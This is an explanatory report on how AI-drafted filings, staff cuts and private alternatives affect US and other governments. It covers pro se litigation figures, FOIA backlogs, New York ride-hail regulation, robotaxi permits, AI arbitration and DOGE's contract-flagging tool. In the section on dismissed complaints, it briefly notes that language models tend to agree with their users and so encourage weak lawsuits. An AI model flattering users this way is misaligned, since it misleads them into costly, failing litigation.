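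The extra cases also generate more work. A docket entry records a step in a case, such as a motion, a response or a judge's order. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of the increase came from additional cases, since entries per case rose by only 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries per case also rose by about 23 percent when both sides had lawyers, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

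Judges resolve about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they did before the pandemic, even though there are far more of these cases. One reason is that they are still a minority of civil filings, so the total has risen by only about 14 percent. Congress controls the number of judges and has added few since 1990, so the courts may find the next increase harder to absorb.

Shah and Levy say their study is descriptive, since everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, leaving no courts without it for comparison. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. Federal agencies have also dropped many cases on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination, leaving people to sue for themselves.

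Debt explains the federal figures poorly, because people sued by their creditors are defendants, and the growth was among plaintiffs. Hard times have raised self-represented filings before, but by less than the recent 79 percent. These filings grew nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, and 42 percent from 2008 to 2012, according to Georgetown Law. The retreat of federal agencies is a more plausible contributor to the jump in 2025, though it came too late to explain the growth in 2024.

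### More citations, more dismissals

*The New Pro Se*, by Cohen-Sasson, found a similar rise in self-representation across 2.8 million federal filings from 2008 to 2025, though the two studies count slightly different sets of cases. The self-represented share was 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release and averaged 16.9 percent after it, reaching 22.3 percent in the final quarter. Cohen-Sasson found no significant jump when ChatGPT came out, but growth sped up from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to about 3, as one would expect if people took up the tools gradually. The paper then tested whether AI-drafted lawsuits do at least as well as others, as might be expected if AI helped people bring good claims that they could never have written themselves.

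Cohen-Sasson then scored 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers for signs of AI drafting, such as sentences of similar length and words that language models overuse. Some human writing also scores high, so the useful measure is the increase in high scores since ChatGPT's release. Among complaints written freely rather than on a court's form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points.

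The high-scoring complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.4 for other recent complaints. But judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and more of their cases ended before the defendant had answered. Their plaintiffs won three of the 47 cases that reached a clear judgment, or 6.4 percent, against 8.4 percent for the rest, but that sample is too small to show a difference.

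Some of the gap in dismissals may come from timing. The comparison covers only cases that had ended, and AI-drafted complaints are mostly recent. Recent cases that have already ended tend to be those that judges dismissed quickly. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by following every case for the same 180 days, and found little change in results. Dismissals went from about 60 to 63 percent of resolved self-represented cases and settlements from 20 to 23 percent, while outright wins stayed below 1 percent. Their figures combine AI-drafted cases with all others, so the two studies don't conflict. If one complaint in seven is AI-drafted and the dismissal rate for those is 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

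A better-looking complaint might still fail for several reasons. A federal judge wants specific facts that make the claim plausible, and a chatbot is better at producing citations than at finding out what happened. Writing a complaint used to be hard enough to deter people with weak claims, and a lawyer might have told them not to sue. Language models tend to agree with their users, which can encourage them to sue. James Tyminski, a defense lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently using AI. The court dismissed her case, though Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

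### Freedom-of-information backlogs

Requests for government records are useful for comparing AI with other causes of overload, because the numbers of requests and staff are public. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a US federal agency for its records. Agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in the 2025 fiscal year, 13.7 percent more than in 2024, according to the Office of Information Policy's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published* (2026). They also processed a record 1,635,055, about 72,000 fewer than they received. Meanwhile, the 25 main agencies lost 16 percent of their full-time FOIA staff, and their backlog of overdue requests grew by 27 percent to 324,543, according to the Office of Government Information Services' *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

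The agencies would have avoided the shortfall if either requests had not risen or staff had not left. If requests had stayed at their 2024 level of about 1.5 million, the agencies would have processed over 130,000 more than they received, even with the staff they lost. If they had instead kept all their staff, and each had handled as many requests as those who remained, they could have processed about 1.9 million, well more than they received. These estimates are rough because people left during the year and one request for emails can take longer than a hundred simple ones.

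Agencies differ widely. The Department of Education lost 54 percent of its FOIA staff, and its backlog grew by 84 percent. The Treasury lost 39 percent, and its backlog hardly changed. The Department of Defense lost only 1 percent, but its backlog still grew by 42 percent. The Small Business Administration increased its FOIA staff by half and cut its backlog by 73 percent. Staff cuts clearly mattered at some agencies, but they can't explain the growth in the backlog at Defense.

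AI's share is much harder to measure. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes a survey of 193 current and recent FOIA staff, in which 46 percent said they had received AI-generated requests and 50 percent didn't know. Most of those who said they had received them thought AI-generated requests made up no more than a tenth of the total. The staff were mostly guessing from odd wording, errors and speed. One reported getting 100 requests within seconds, which a simple script could also have sent. Even a small share could matter, since 5 percent of all requests would be about 85,000, more than the year's shortfall.

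Organized groups didn't need a language model to send records requests in bulk. CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) reports that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, filed thousands in 2024, sometimes several a minute, and that Metric Media, a right-wing network of news sites, has filed thousands with public bodies. Those numbers are small compared with the 1.5 million federal requests, so they can't account for the near doubling of federal requests in five years. Bulk requests can still tie up a particular office, especially if they ask for emails, which staff named as the hardest records to process.

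Backlog figures also leave out the worst failures, because an agency that stops taking in requests can report no new backlog while denying the public any access. One person in the survey worked at an agency that had received no requests since February 2025 because it had laid off its intake team. The federal job cuts, a political decision, did more damage there than any number of AI-written letters could have.

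### Using rights that were too expensive before

Georgetown Law objects to describing people without lawyers as a burden on the courts. It argues that the state promised these people a hearing, that AI has made one affordable, and that a government with more claimants is doing more of its job. Nan Zhong wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organizations, but none took the cases, so he and his son used AI to draft their own complaints. They have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

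The court figures support this objection. If AI had mainly brought in hopeless claims, the rates of settlement and dismissal should have worsened as the number of cases grew. They stayed roughly level, so the number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose, from about 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900. A settlement doesn't prove that a claim was good, because a company may pay just to avoid legal fees, and AI makes it cheaper to impose those fees on someone else. But companies may settle cases brought by lawyers for the same reason.

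Courts waive the filing fee for people who can't afford it. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent after ChatGPT's release, so the new plaintiffs are not mainly the poorest. The number with waivers probably still rose by around 30 percent, because there were so many more plaintiffs. Among people who wrote free-form complaints, those whose complaints showed signs of AI drafting were more likely to be first-time filers, which counts against the idea that a few habitual litigants are responsible for the increase.

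Companies can also use AI against citizens. Georgetown Law warns that debt collectors are using it to file lawsuits in bulk, and that they often win because the debtor never responds. Most such cases are in state courts, which handle over 90 percent of civil litigation and have simpler rules than federal courts. Evidence from federal courts may therefore not show the largest gains or losses for people without lawyers.

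Whether AI-drafted claims and appeals weaken the state depends partly on what it could handle before. A government that grants everyone a right of appeal but could hear only a tenth of the possible appeals never had the capacity its laws implied. Some governments plan on people not using all their rights. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, according to Schmitz and colleagues, so a rise in claims by people who were always eligible would exceed the budget. AI would then reveal an existing weakness. But an office that can't decide an appeal for three years has still failed the person waiting, whether or not the other applicants deserve their hearings.

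So far, the evidence from courts looks more like wider access than collapse, while FOIA offices are increasingly failing, for several reasons. Shah and Levy warn of another danger to the state, that people will sue federal agencies faster than the agencies can respond, especially in civil rights, immigration and benefits cases. Cohen-Sasson found a large rise in self-representation in civil rights cases, but the share of litigants representing themselves fell in immigration and Social Security cases.

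### Fees, limits, triage and automation

Governments usually start by making it harder to apply, because they can do that quickly. The simplest way is to charge a fee. If each request costs \$5, a curious citizen pays \$5 to send one, while someone who sends 10,000 automated requests pays \$50,000. A fee does less to deter people with a lot at stake. Federal courts charge \$405 to file a lawsuit, yet self-represented cases still rose by 79 percent. Fees also fall hardest on people with little money, and charging for information requests weakens one of the public's checks on the government.

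An Australian government bill proposed fees for freedom of information requests, a ban on anonymous requests and a 40-hour limit on the time officials would spend on each one. Clancy Moore of Transparency International Australia said the bill would have made a broken system worse, according to LSJ's *Government backs down on FOI law reforms*. The government withdrew it in March 2026, but a minister said it would return in revised form, according to InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026). Such limits would preserve the state's ability to act by protecting officials' time, but would also make the state harder to hold to account.

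Limits can be more precise than fees. Connecticut lets officials ignore a "vexatious" requester for up to a year, though the state has rarely used the rule. The Netherlands stopped middlemen from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations, which removed the incentive to file them in bulk and left homeowners free to object. A cap on requests per person works only if the office can tell people apart, so it may require digital identity checks. Those checks would help stop bots, but they would also prevent people from asking about the government anonymously.

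The Fair Work Commission is testing a form of triage, which means sorting cases so that easy ones don't wait behind hard ones. Staff contact both sides, ideally within 14 days, and try to settle the dispute before a formal conference. Many cases end quickly this way, according to the commission's *General Manager statement* (2026). Quick contact can spare a worker months of waiting and an employer the cost of answering a hopeless claim. But it also gives staff more influence over which disputes reach a tribunal member, and a worker without a lawyer may accept too little. The process still needs staff, and the commission must cut its budget by about 11 percent, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals 'perfect storm' as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026).

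AI could help public offices handle more submissions without many more staff. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded to floods of submissions with AI tools, mostly for a single step such as detecting forged medical certificates. Almost a fifth of US agencies use machine learning on FOIA requests, for example to find records or suggest what to black out. RadicalxChange proposes software for public consultations that groups similar letters and looks for views shared by people who otherwise disagree, so sending 10,000 copies of one argument would give it no extra weight. The public would still have to trust whoever decides which letters count as similar.

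An agency that went further and let AI decide appeals could answer people in minutes, and a flood of appeals would no longer exhaust its staff. It would also become a system-level bureaucracy, and whoever controlled its software could at once make every appeal harder to win. Rozenshtein fears a president might use a cognitive proxy in a similar way. Courts and legislatures could require a human decision in contested cases, but that would bring back the shortage of officials.

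Simpler rules reduce the work on both sides. US agencies are supposed to publish any record that people have requested at least three times, but they often don't, even though publishing it would make further requests unnecessary. A benefits office could go further and pay eligible people without an application. Schmitz and colleagues point out that such reforms can take years and often need new laws, and the redesigns they found in response to floods of submissions were all small. Automatic payment also requires the government to know a lot about people. To pay a disabled parent the right amount without asking her anything, it would need up-to-date records of her income, her health and who lives in her home.

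## Private companies taking over regulation, arbitration and security

Samuel Hammond expects AI to make private alternatives to government services so good that people leave one service after another, until the state has little left to do. A builder who can't wait for a court can already take a dispute to a private arbitrator, and a neighborhood that has lost patience with the police can hire guards.

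### How leaving could weaken what remains

Hammond expects private companies to adopt AI sooner. They can also exclude people and monitor them by contract. If these advantages draw customers away from a public service, it can become more expensive for those who stay. Suppose an inspection agency costs \$10 million a year to run, however many firms it inspects, and 10,000 firms share the bill at \$1,000 each. If half of them switch to a private inspector with better software, the fee for the rest doubles to \$2,000, and more of them have a reason to leave.

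A tax-funded service is less exposed to private competition, because a neighborhood that hires guards still pays for the police. The police lose money only if the residents then vote for lower taxes, which they may well do. The residents also stop complaining about slow patrols, which removes some of the pressure to improve them.

Firms can switch from a public inspector to a private one only if the law accepts the private inspector's approval. Hammond's main precedent, ride-hailing in New York, is a useful test because the city kept detailed records of how people traveled and could change the rules.

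### How far New York's taxis fell

In his third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond says taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. He concludes that control of the market passed from a public commission to competing private platforms, which use ratings to police drivers and riders.

Taxis' share of trips also fell sharply in the city's figures, but by less. Uber arrived in 2011. The Citizens Budget Commission's *Taxis, Taxes, and the MTA Funding Gap* estimates that in mid-2015 yellow taxis still made just over half of all for-hire trips, and the green taxis that serve the outer boroughs made another 7 percent. The table combines these estimates with figures from the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), the city agency that licenses the industry. The later shares come from the *2018 TLC Factbook*, the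 *2020 TLC Factbook*, and trip totals that the agency's acting commissioner gave the city council in *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines* (2026).

| Year | Yellow and green taxis | Uber, Lyft and similar apps | Other car services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 60% | 17% | about 22% |
| 2016 | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| 2019 | 25% | 69% | 6% |
| 2025 | about 15% | 76% | 9% |

A starting taxi share near 90 percent is possible only if the count leaves out the neighborhood car services and corporate black cars that New Yorkers already booked by phone. If only taxis and apps are counted, the taxi share was about 78 percent in mid-2015 and higher in earlier years.

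Taxis' share of the combined market fell below 10 percent only in the pandemic, dropping from a quarter in January 2020 to 7.5 percent that June, according to City Monitor. Taxis have since partly recovered, making 16 percent more trips in 2025 than in 2024.

Part of the recovery comes from Uber itself, which now passes some of the ride requests made in its app to city-licensed taxis. In its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination*, the TLC reported more than 800,000 of these requests in Manhattan in a single month. If drivers completed all of them, those rides would make up about a fifth of a typical month's taxi trips.

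### What the city did about the apps

Hammond's description fits San Francisco and Washington better than New York. New York's subway is a public service, but private owners ran the city's taxis under city licenses, and the apps needed licenses too. The City of New York's *For-Hire Vehicle Transportation Study* (2016) explains that the Taxi and Limousine Commission treated Uber and Lyft as black car companies. Their drivers needed commercial licenses and background checks, and the city inspected their cars. In San Francisco and Washington, people could offer rides in their own cars without a commercial license, and the companies were responsible for background checks and training.

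The apps did escape some important controls at first. The city had limited the number of taxis since 1937 and set their fares, but an app company could add as many cars as it wanted and set its own prices. In 2018, the city council paused new for-hire car licenses and gave the TLC power over the number of these cars for the first time. The council planned the pause for one year, but in February 2026 the TLC was still giving new licenses only to wheelchair-accessible cars, and the licensed fleet was 14 percent smaller than in August 2019.

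The city also created a special license for companies that dispatch more than 10,000 trips a day. Uber and Lyft, the only current holders, have to report where and when each trip starts and ends and what the driver earns. Since 2019, they have also had to pay drivers a minimum per trip, which the TLC originally set so that a full-time driver would earn at least \$15 an hour after expenses.

The companies found a way around the pay rule. The rule requires higher pay per trip when drivers spend more of their working time without passengers, to make up for the time spent waiting. If the city wants a driver to gross \$30 an hour and passengers fill 30 minutes of each hour, the company has to pay \$1 per passenger minute. If the company locks the driver out of the app for 20 of the idle minutes, it records 30 busy minutes out of 40 and has to pay only 67 cents per passenger minute, so the driver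 makes \$20 for the same hour in the car.

Some drivers said lockouts had cost them nearly half their income. In June 2025, the TLC voted to restrict lockouts, raise minimum pay and change how it measures drivers' working time. Hines credits the pay rules with helping to raise full-time app drivers' median gross pay from \$46 an hour in 2019 to \$61 in 2025, though those figures don't account for inflation or the cost of running a car.

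New York City has begun to regulate the ratings and dismissals that Hammond saw as a replacement for licensing. In June 2026, Lyft joined Uber in suing to block a law that limits their ability to remove drivers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026). The companies argue that the law would force them to keep dangerous drivers.

By most measures, the industry regulated by New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) has grown. For-hire cars made about 766,000 trips a day in 2016 and roughly 880,000 in 2025. The TLC had 299,117 active licenses at the end of 2025 and approved twelve sets of new rules that year, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It has 546 authorized posts. It can also place new requirements on ride-hail companies, such as sending a quarter of their 2026 trips to electric or wheelchair-accessible cars.

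The city did lose control over prices. It set the fare for most taxi rides, so as taxis declined, the share of trips it priced fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. Controlling fares has not protected taxi drivers, either. Khalifeh (2026) reported in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* that the TLC has approved one fare increase in 14 years and that yellow cab drivers take home an average of \$40,000 to \$58,000 a year before tax.

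The city was also slow to recover its authority, and it failed the people who had relied on its rules. It limited the number of Uber's cars seven years after the company arrived, and by then many owners of medallions, the permits that every yellow taxi needs, had been ruined. A medallion once sold for more than \$1 million, but by 2020 the price was about \$200,000. At least eight drivers died by suicide in 2018.

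### Who paid for the subway

New York also provides a test of whether people who leave stop paying for what remains. In 2015, taxi passengers paid 50 cents a ride to the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway and buses, and 30 cents toward wheelchair-accessible taxis. App passengers paid sales tax instead. The tax on a \$27 fare was about \$2.40, but only 10 cents went to the MTA.

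Each passenger who switched therefore cost the subway money while raising the total that governments collected. The Citizens Budget Commission projected that, if apps kept growing fast, the MTA would receive \$92 million from for-hire rides in 2019 instead of \$98 million. The city and state would receive \$272 million instead of \$166 million, partly because people would take more trips overall. Legislators could fix this by changing the tax rules, which sent the money to the wrong place. The congestion charge that began in 2025 adds \$1.50 to an app trip in central Manhattan and 75 cents to a taxi trip.

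That remedy worked because every ride takes place on city streets and leaves a record. A government would find it harder to tax a service that people provide to each other privately or that a company can move to another state.

### Robotaxi permits in California

Hammond expected driverless taxis to reduce public control further. In his scenario, the federal car safety regulator, NHTSA, has lost its purpose by the early 2030s because most cars drive themselves.

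In California, a robotaxi company needs permits from two state agencies to run a commercial service. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether its cars may drive without a person at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may charge passengers. In August 2023, the commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco, although city officials had objected.

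That October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars weren't safe for the public and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless service across the country, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and continued carrying passengers.

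Like the Tesla recall over rolling stops, the suspension suggests that automation can give a regulator more control, because the regulator has to deal with only one company and one program. No city could have taken thousands of human drivers off the road in a day for sharing a bad habit. From July 2026, a 2024 California law also lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

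A regulator can also lose control if a city comes to depend on one robotaxi company. Suspending a small service inconveniences few people, but officials may hesitate to suspend the only fleet once most residents have sold their cars and have no other way to get to work.

### Arbitration by AI

A limited version of the AI arbitration that Hammond forecast for the 2030s already exists. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases that the parties agree to resolve using only documents. The software analyzes the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before it becomes final.

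An arbitrator can decide that a builder owes \$80,000 but can't take the money from the builder's bank account. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, the winner can ask a court to confirm the award, which then has the force of a court judgment. The court can refuse if, for example, the arbitrator was corrupt or clearly biased, but it normally won't correct an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law. The private body therefore has real power over the result but relies on the state to enforce it. It is less clear how a court would treat an award that no human had reviewed, since Congress wrote the law with human arbitrators in mind.

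An arbitrator's authority also comes from an agreement, so it doesn't extend to a pedestrian who never signed one, or to a criminal charge. Companies extend that authority by putting arbitration clauses in contracts that customers and employees rarely read, but legislators can limit those clauses. In 2022, Congress let people who allege sexual harassment or assault go to court even if they had signed a contract with such a clause.

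If simple contract disputes moved from the courts to arbitration, judges would have more time for the growing number of cases that people bring without lawyers, which could strengthen the state. But arbitration is usually private and sets no precedent. If most construction disputes went to arbitration, judges would rarely rule on new kinds of contract, and builders would have to guess how the law applies to them.

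Private security depends on the state in a similar way. Guards can watch cameras and refuse visitors entry, and software can recognize a known burglar at the gate. But the guards rely on trespass law to keep him out, and they can hold him only until the police arrive. Detaining him any longer takes police, prosecutors and prisons. A private force that punished people without a court's permission would be much closer to the armed groups in Lebanon, and to an Absent Leviathan.

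### Licensed private regulators of AI

Some reformers want the government to hand over part of its work. In *Private Governance*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the AI policy organization Fathom, describe a plan for private regulators of AI. Hadfield proposed an early version in 2019 with Jack Clark, who was then OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic. California's legislature considered a version as SB 813, which had not passed at the time of the interview.

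A public body, such as the state attorney general or a new safety board, would set the goals. It might require that AI systems not help anyone develop biological weapons, or that self-driving cars be safer than human drivers. Approved private certifiers would compete to write the detailed standards, check that companies met them and report the results to the government and the public. Companies could choose whether to take part, and those that met a certifier's standards would receive some protection from lawsuits over harm their systems caused.

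Hadfield argues that legislatures and agencies can't learn what is happening inside a fast-moving industry quickly enough to write good technical rules. Freedman ran Colorado's introduction of legal marijuana, where officials didn't foresee problems with edible products and had to revise the rules as those problems appeared. He also thinks detailed government rules encourage companies to hand a checklist to their compliance department and carry on as before.

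The plan depends on the state at every stage. Without liability law, companies would have no lawsuits to fear and little reason to pay a certifier. Hadfield argues more broadly that markets rest on public rules about contracts, property and fraud. She recalls that many economists expected markets to flourish in the former Soviet Union once the government withdrew, but that this didn't happen because those rules were missing.

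The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked what would stop companies from choosing the most lax certifier. Suppose certification from either a strict or a lax certifier saves a company \$12 million a year in expected legal costs. If the strict certifier's standards cost \$10 million to meet and the lax one's cost \$2 million, the company gains \$8 million more by choosing the lax one. Competition improves safety only if the government can recognize a lax certifier and withdraw its approval.

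The government could measure a private certifier's results more easily for some goals than for others. Car crashes are common enough that officials could compare certified fleets with human drivers every year. But a certifier that was careless about biological weapons might have a perfect record until the first disaster. For rare harms, the government would have to judge the certifier's methods, which takes much of the expertise that private certification is supposed to make unnecessary.

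### When the contractor knows more than the agency

Courts, permits and liability rules have thus remained essential even where private companies do most of the work. But Hammond could reply that an agency can keep all its legal powers and still be unable to use them well if the companies it oversees are the only ones who understand what is going on. In his scenario the federal government still exists, but as a "glorified nexus of competitive contracts."

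California's DMV had the power to stop Cruise, but it needed the company's video to learn what had happened. According to the department, Cruise first showed officials footage that ended before the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian. New York wrote a careful formula for ride-hail drivers' pay, and the companies met it on paper by controlling which drivers could log in. Officials found out in both cases, partly because a woman had been injured in the first and thousands of drivers were angry in the second. If a certifier's test of an AI model is flawed, there might be no injured person or angry workers to alert officials.

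New York has protected itself better than most by requiring companies to provide information as a condition of their licenses. When Uber began sending its customers to taxis, the TLC changed its reporting rules so that it could count those requests. It also based its 2025 increase in drivers' pay on an independent study of their costs, so it depended less on the companies' account of them. Agencies that buy their software from the companies they oversee, or that have lost the staff who could question it, are in a weaker position. The federal government runs this risk on a much larger scale by relying on Palantir and the AI labs.

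AI could also reduce an agency's disadvantage. The TLC could never have had staff check driver pay on each of the 243 million trips Uber and Lyft completed in 2025. Software could check them all, if the companies kept honest records and the agency employed someone who could detect false ones.

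## US civil service cuts and immigration enforcement, 2025 to 2026

The US federal government lost about a ninth of its civilian staff between the end of 2024 and January 2026. Over the same months, Congress gave federal immigration police more money than they had ever had. This period is therefore a test of whether a state can weaken and strengthen at the same time, and of how much AI contributed to either change.

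### 256,000 fewer employees

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, collected staff figures from 22 large agencies, all of which shrank. Their combined civilian workforce fell 11.3 percent, from 2.27 million to 2.01 million, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The table shows half of the agencies.

| Agency | Main work | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change |
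|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | School funding, student loans | 4,273 | 2,326 | −45.6% |
| Housing and Urban Development | Housing aid | 8,090 | 5,625 | −30.5% |
| Treasury | Taxes, payments | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26.1% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Pollution rules | 16,990 | 12,956 | −23.7% |
| Labor | Workplace rules | 14,504 | 11,155 | −23.1% |
| Health and Human Services | Health programs, research | 93,035 | 74,795 | −19.6% |
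| Social Security Administration | Pensions, disability benefits | 57,952 | 49,988 | −13.7% |
| Defense (civilians) | Military support | 778,188 | 695,248 | −10.7% |
| Justice | Prosecution, federal police, prisons | 117,379 | 107,066 | −8.8% |
| Veterans Affairs | Veterans' health care | 480,075 | 445,256 | −7.3% |
| Homeland Security | Immigration, borders, airports, disasters | 231,337 | 229,342 | −0.9% |

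The US Agency for International Development, which ran foreign aid, did not answer GAO's requests, but personnel records show that its staff fell from 4,895 to 258.

Agencies that regulate or pay benefits mostly lost a larger share of their staff than agencies that police people, though Veterans Affairs is an exception. Headcount is only a rough guide to capacity, because an agency can drop its least useful work first, and GAO's figures leave out contractors. But the fall in tax audits and growing backlogs of records requests suggest much of the lost work mattered.

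The federal workforce shrank partly because agencies did not replace many of the people who left. About 378,000 employees left, and agencies hired 127,000. The Social Security Administration lost 8,146 people and hired 91. The Department of Homeland Security, with a tenth of the workforce, made a fifth of the hires because the president's hiring freeze allowed exemptions for immigration enforcement, national security and public safety.

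### What DOGE used AI for

The best-documented AI tool used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) helped choose contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2025, a DOGE software engineer with no background in health care or government wrote the program, which labeled contracts "munchable" if the department could supposedly do without them. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and reported that the program flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

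The program used a language model first to extract facts such as a contract's value, and then to classify the contract as "munchable" or not. Both passes used only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or a few pages. The instructions exempted "core medical/benefits" work without defining the term, ProPublica found. The model's output listed more than a thousand contracts at \$34 million each, though some were worth as little as \$35,000.

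The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, acknowledged errors but said that department staff corrected them and that nobody ended a contract "without human review," according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts*. But human review can be cursory. Before Lavingia arrived, DOGE was already picking contracts to cancel, and employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend one. An internal email limited their answers to 255 characters.

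Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 canceled contracts, ProPublica reported. Even if the software had flagged all of them, the department kept roughly two-thirds or more of the flagged contracts. At least one flagged contract, for maintaining a gene-sequencing device, ended. Outsiders can't tell how many other cancellations began with the software, because the department's lists of cancellations were incomplete and contained errors. The department also didn't disclose AI's role, according to GIJN, an association of investigative journalists.

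The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE had built an AI tool to find federal regulations to repeal, aiming to eliminate half of them, and that the housing department had used it on more than 1,000 sections of its rules.

These tools gave a few outsiders a quick, inaccurate way to carry out an administration's wishes across an agency they didn't understand. The tools resemble a crude version of Alan Rozenshtein's cognitive proxy, used to make the government do less.

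### Why AI explains little of the job losses

Based on GAO's breakdown of how people left, AI could account for at most about one in seven departures. Retirements and resignations make up 83 percent. They include about 129,000 people who took deferred resignation, an offer of several months' paid leave to anyone who agreed to quit. The administration made that offer to the whole civilian workforce eight days after Donald Trump took office, so no software had to select who received it. Dismissals, expired temporary appointments and layoffs, where a program could have chosen who left, make up about 14 percent. There is no evidence that a program chose all of those people.

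AI could have indirectly encouraged resignations if employees feared that software was reading their replies to mass emails about their work. But officials had also sent these employees written threats of layoffs.

The cuts also went further than the administration's published plan. In May 2025, the president's budget proposed a net reduction of about 140,000 employees, or 6 percent. By November, the workforce was nearly 10 percent smaller, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*. The center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Congress had already funded the staff whom the administration removed. Samuel Hammond forecasts that agencies will fail because AI overwhelms them and they can't adapt, but in 2025 the president deliberately shrank them before that happened.

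### Money and officers for immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Homeland Security agency that arrests, detains and deports people inside the country, expanded during the civil service cuts. In July 2025, Congress passed a tax and spending law that gave ICE about \$45 billion for detention and \$30 billion for hiring, transport and other enforcement, to spend by September 2029. ICE's regular budget was about \$10 billion a year, and the new money, spread over four years, would nearly triple it.

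ICE's staff had grown by about 30 percent by November 2025, according to personnel data summarized in The Gentle Light's *220,000 Fewer Workers*. In January 2026, Homeland Security announced that ICE had gone from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000. The first figure covers all employees and stops earlier. If ICE began with about 20,000 employees, a 30 percent rise would be 6,000 people. Homeland Security as a whole shrank by about 2,000, so its other branches would have lost roughly 8,000.

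The number of people in ICE detention rose from about 39,000 in January 2025 to about 69,000 a year later, according to TRAC, a research group that compiles the agency's figures. Congress used an ordinary spending law to pay for the officers and detention cells that the government lacked in Rozenshtein's example of automated orders against visa overstayers.

### Linking the government's files

An executive order of March 20, 2025, directed agencies to eliminate "information silos." Agencies were to give officials chosen by the president or by agency heads full access to unclassified records, and to remove internal rules that stopped them from sharing data with one another. The order also sought access to data from state programs that receive federal money. It applied only as far as the law allowed, so privacy laws still bound the agencies.

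Much of the later litigation was about what those laws allowed. In June 2025, the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued. That summer, the federal agency that runs Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, agreed to give ICE data on enrollees. Twenty states sued, and in August a judge in California blocked the use of their residents' data. In December, the same judge allowed ICE to have basic details such as addresses, but not medical records.

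ICE's main tool for using such data is supposed to be ImmigrationOS. In April 2025, the agency agreed to pay Palantir about \$30 million to build it, with a first version due that September. Under the contract, the software would help ICE choose whom to arrest, record who had left the country on their own, and follow each case from identification to removal. It covers more of the steps from data to action than the examples in Rozenshtein's lecture, which each stopped partway.

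No one has publicly measured how many arrests or deportations ICE's ImmigrationOS software has added. Total arrests can't be used to isolate its effect because ICE's orders, budget and staff also changed in the same months. Comparing field offices that got the software on different dates might isolate it, but ICE would have to release those dates.

ICE and border agents now use facial recognition on the street. Their phone app, Mobile Fortify, which 404 Media revealed in June 2025, photographs a face and compares it with government databases. Illinois and Chicago sued Homeland Security over its enforcement tactics in January 2026, and according to their complaint, agents have used the app more than 100,000 times. That count doesn't show how many identifications were correct or how many led to an arrest. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE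 had told his staff that officers could treat a match as definitive even when a birth certificate contradicted it. If so, officers could accept a mistaken match over evidence of US citizenship, when the mistake would do the most harm.

### The IRS and 1.28 million names

The best figures on what ICE gained from linked data come from tax records, because judges made the government produce those figures. After Watergate, Congress barred the IRS from sharing tax information with other agencies, with strict exceptions. One exception lets an agency conducting a criminal investigation unrelated to tax ask for a person's address if it supplies the person's name and an address it already has, and if the officials who receive the answer are "personally and directly engaged" in the case.

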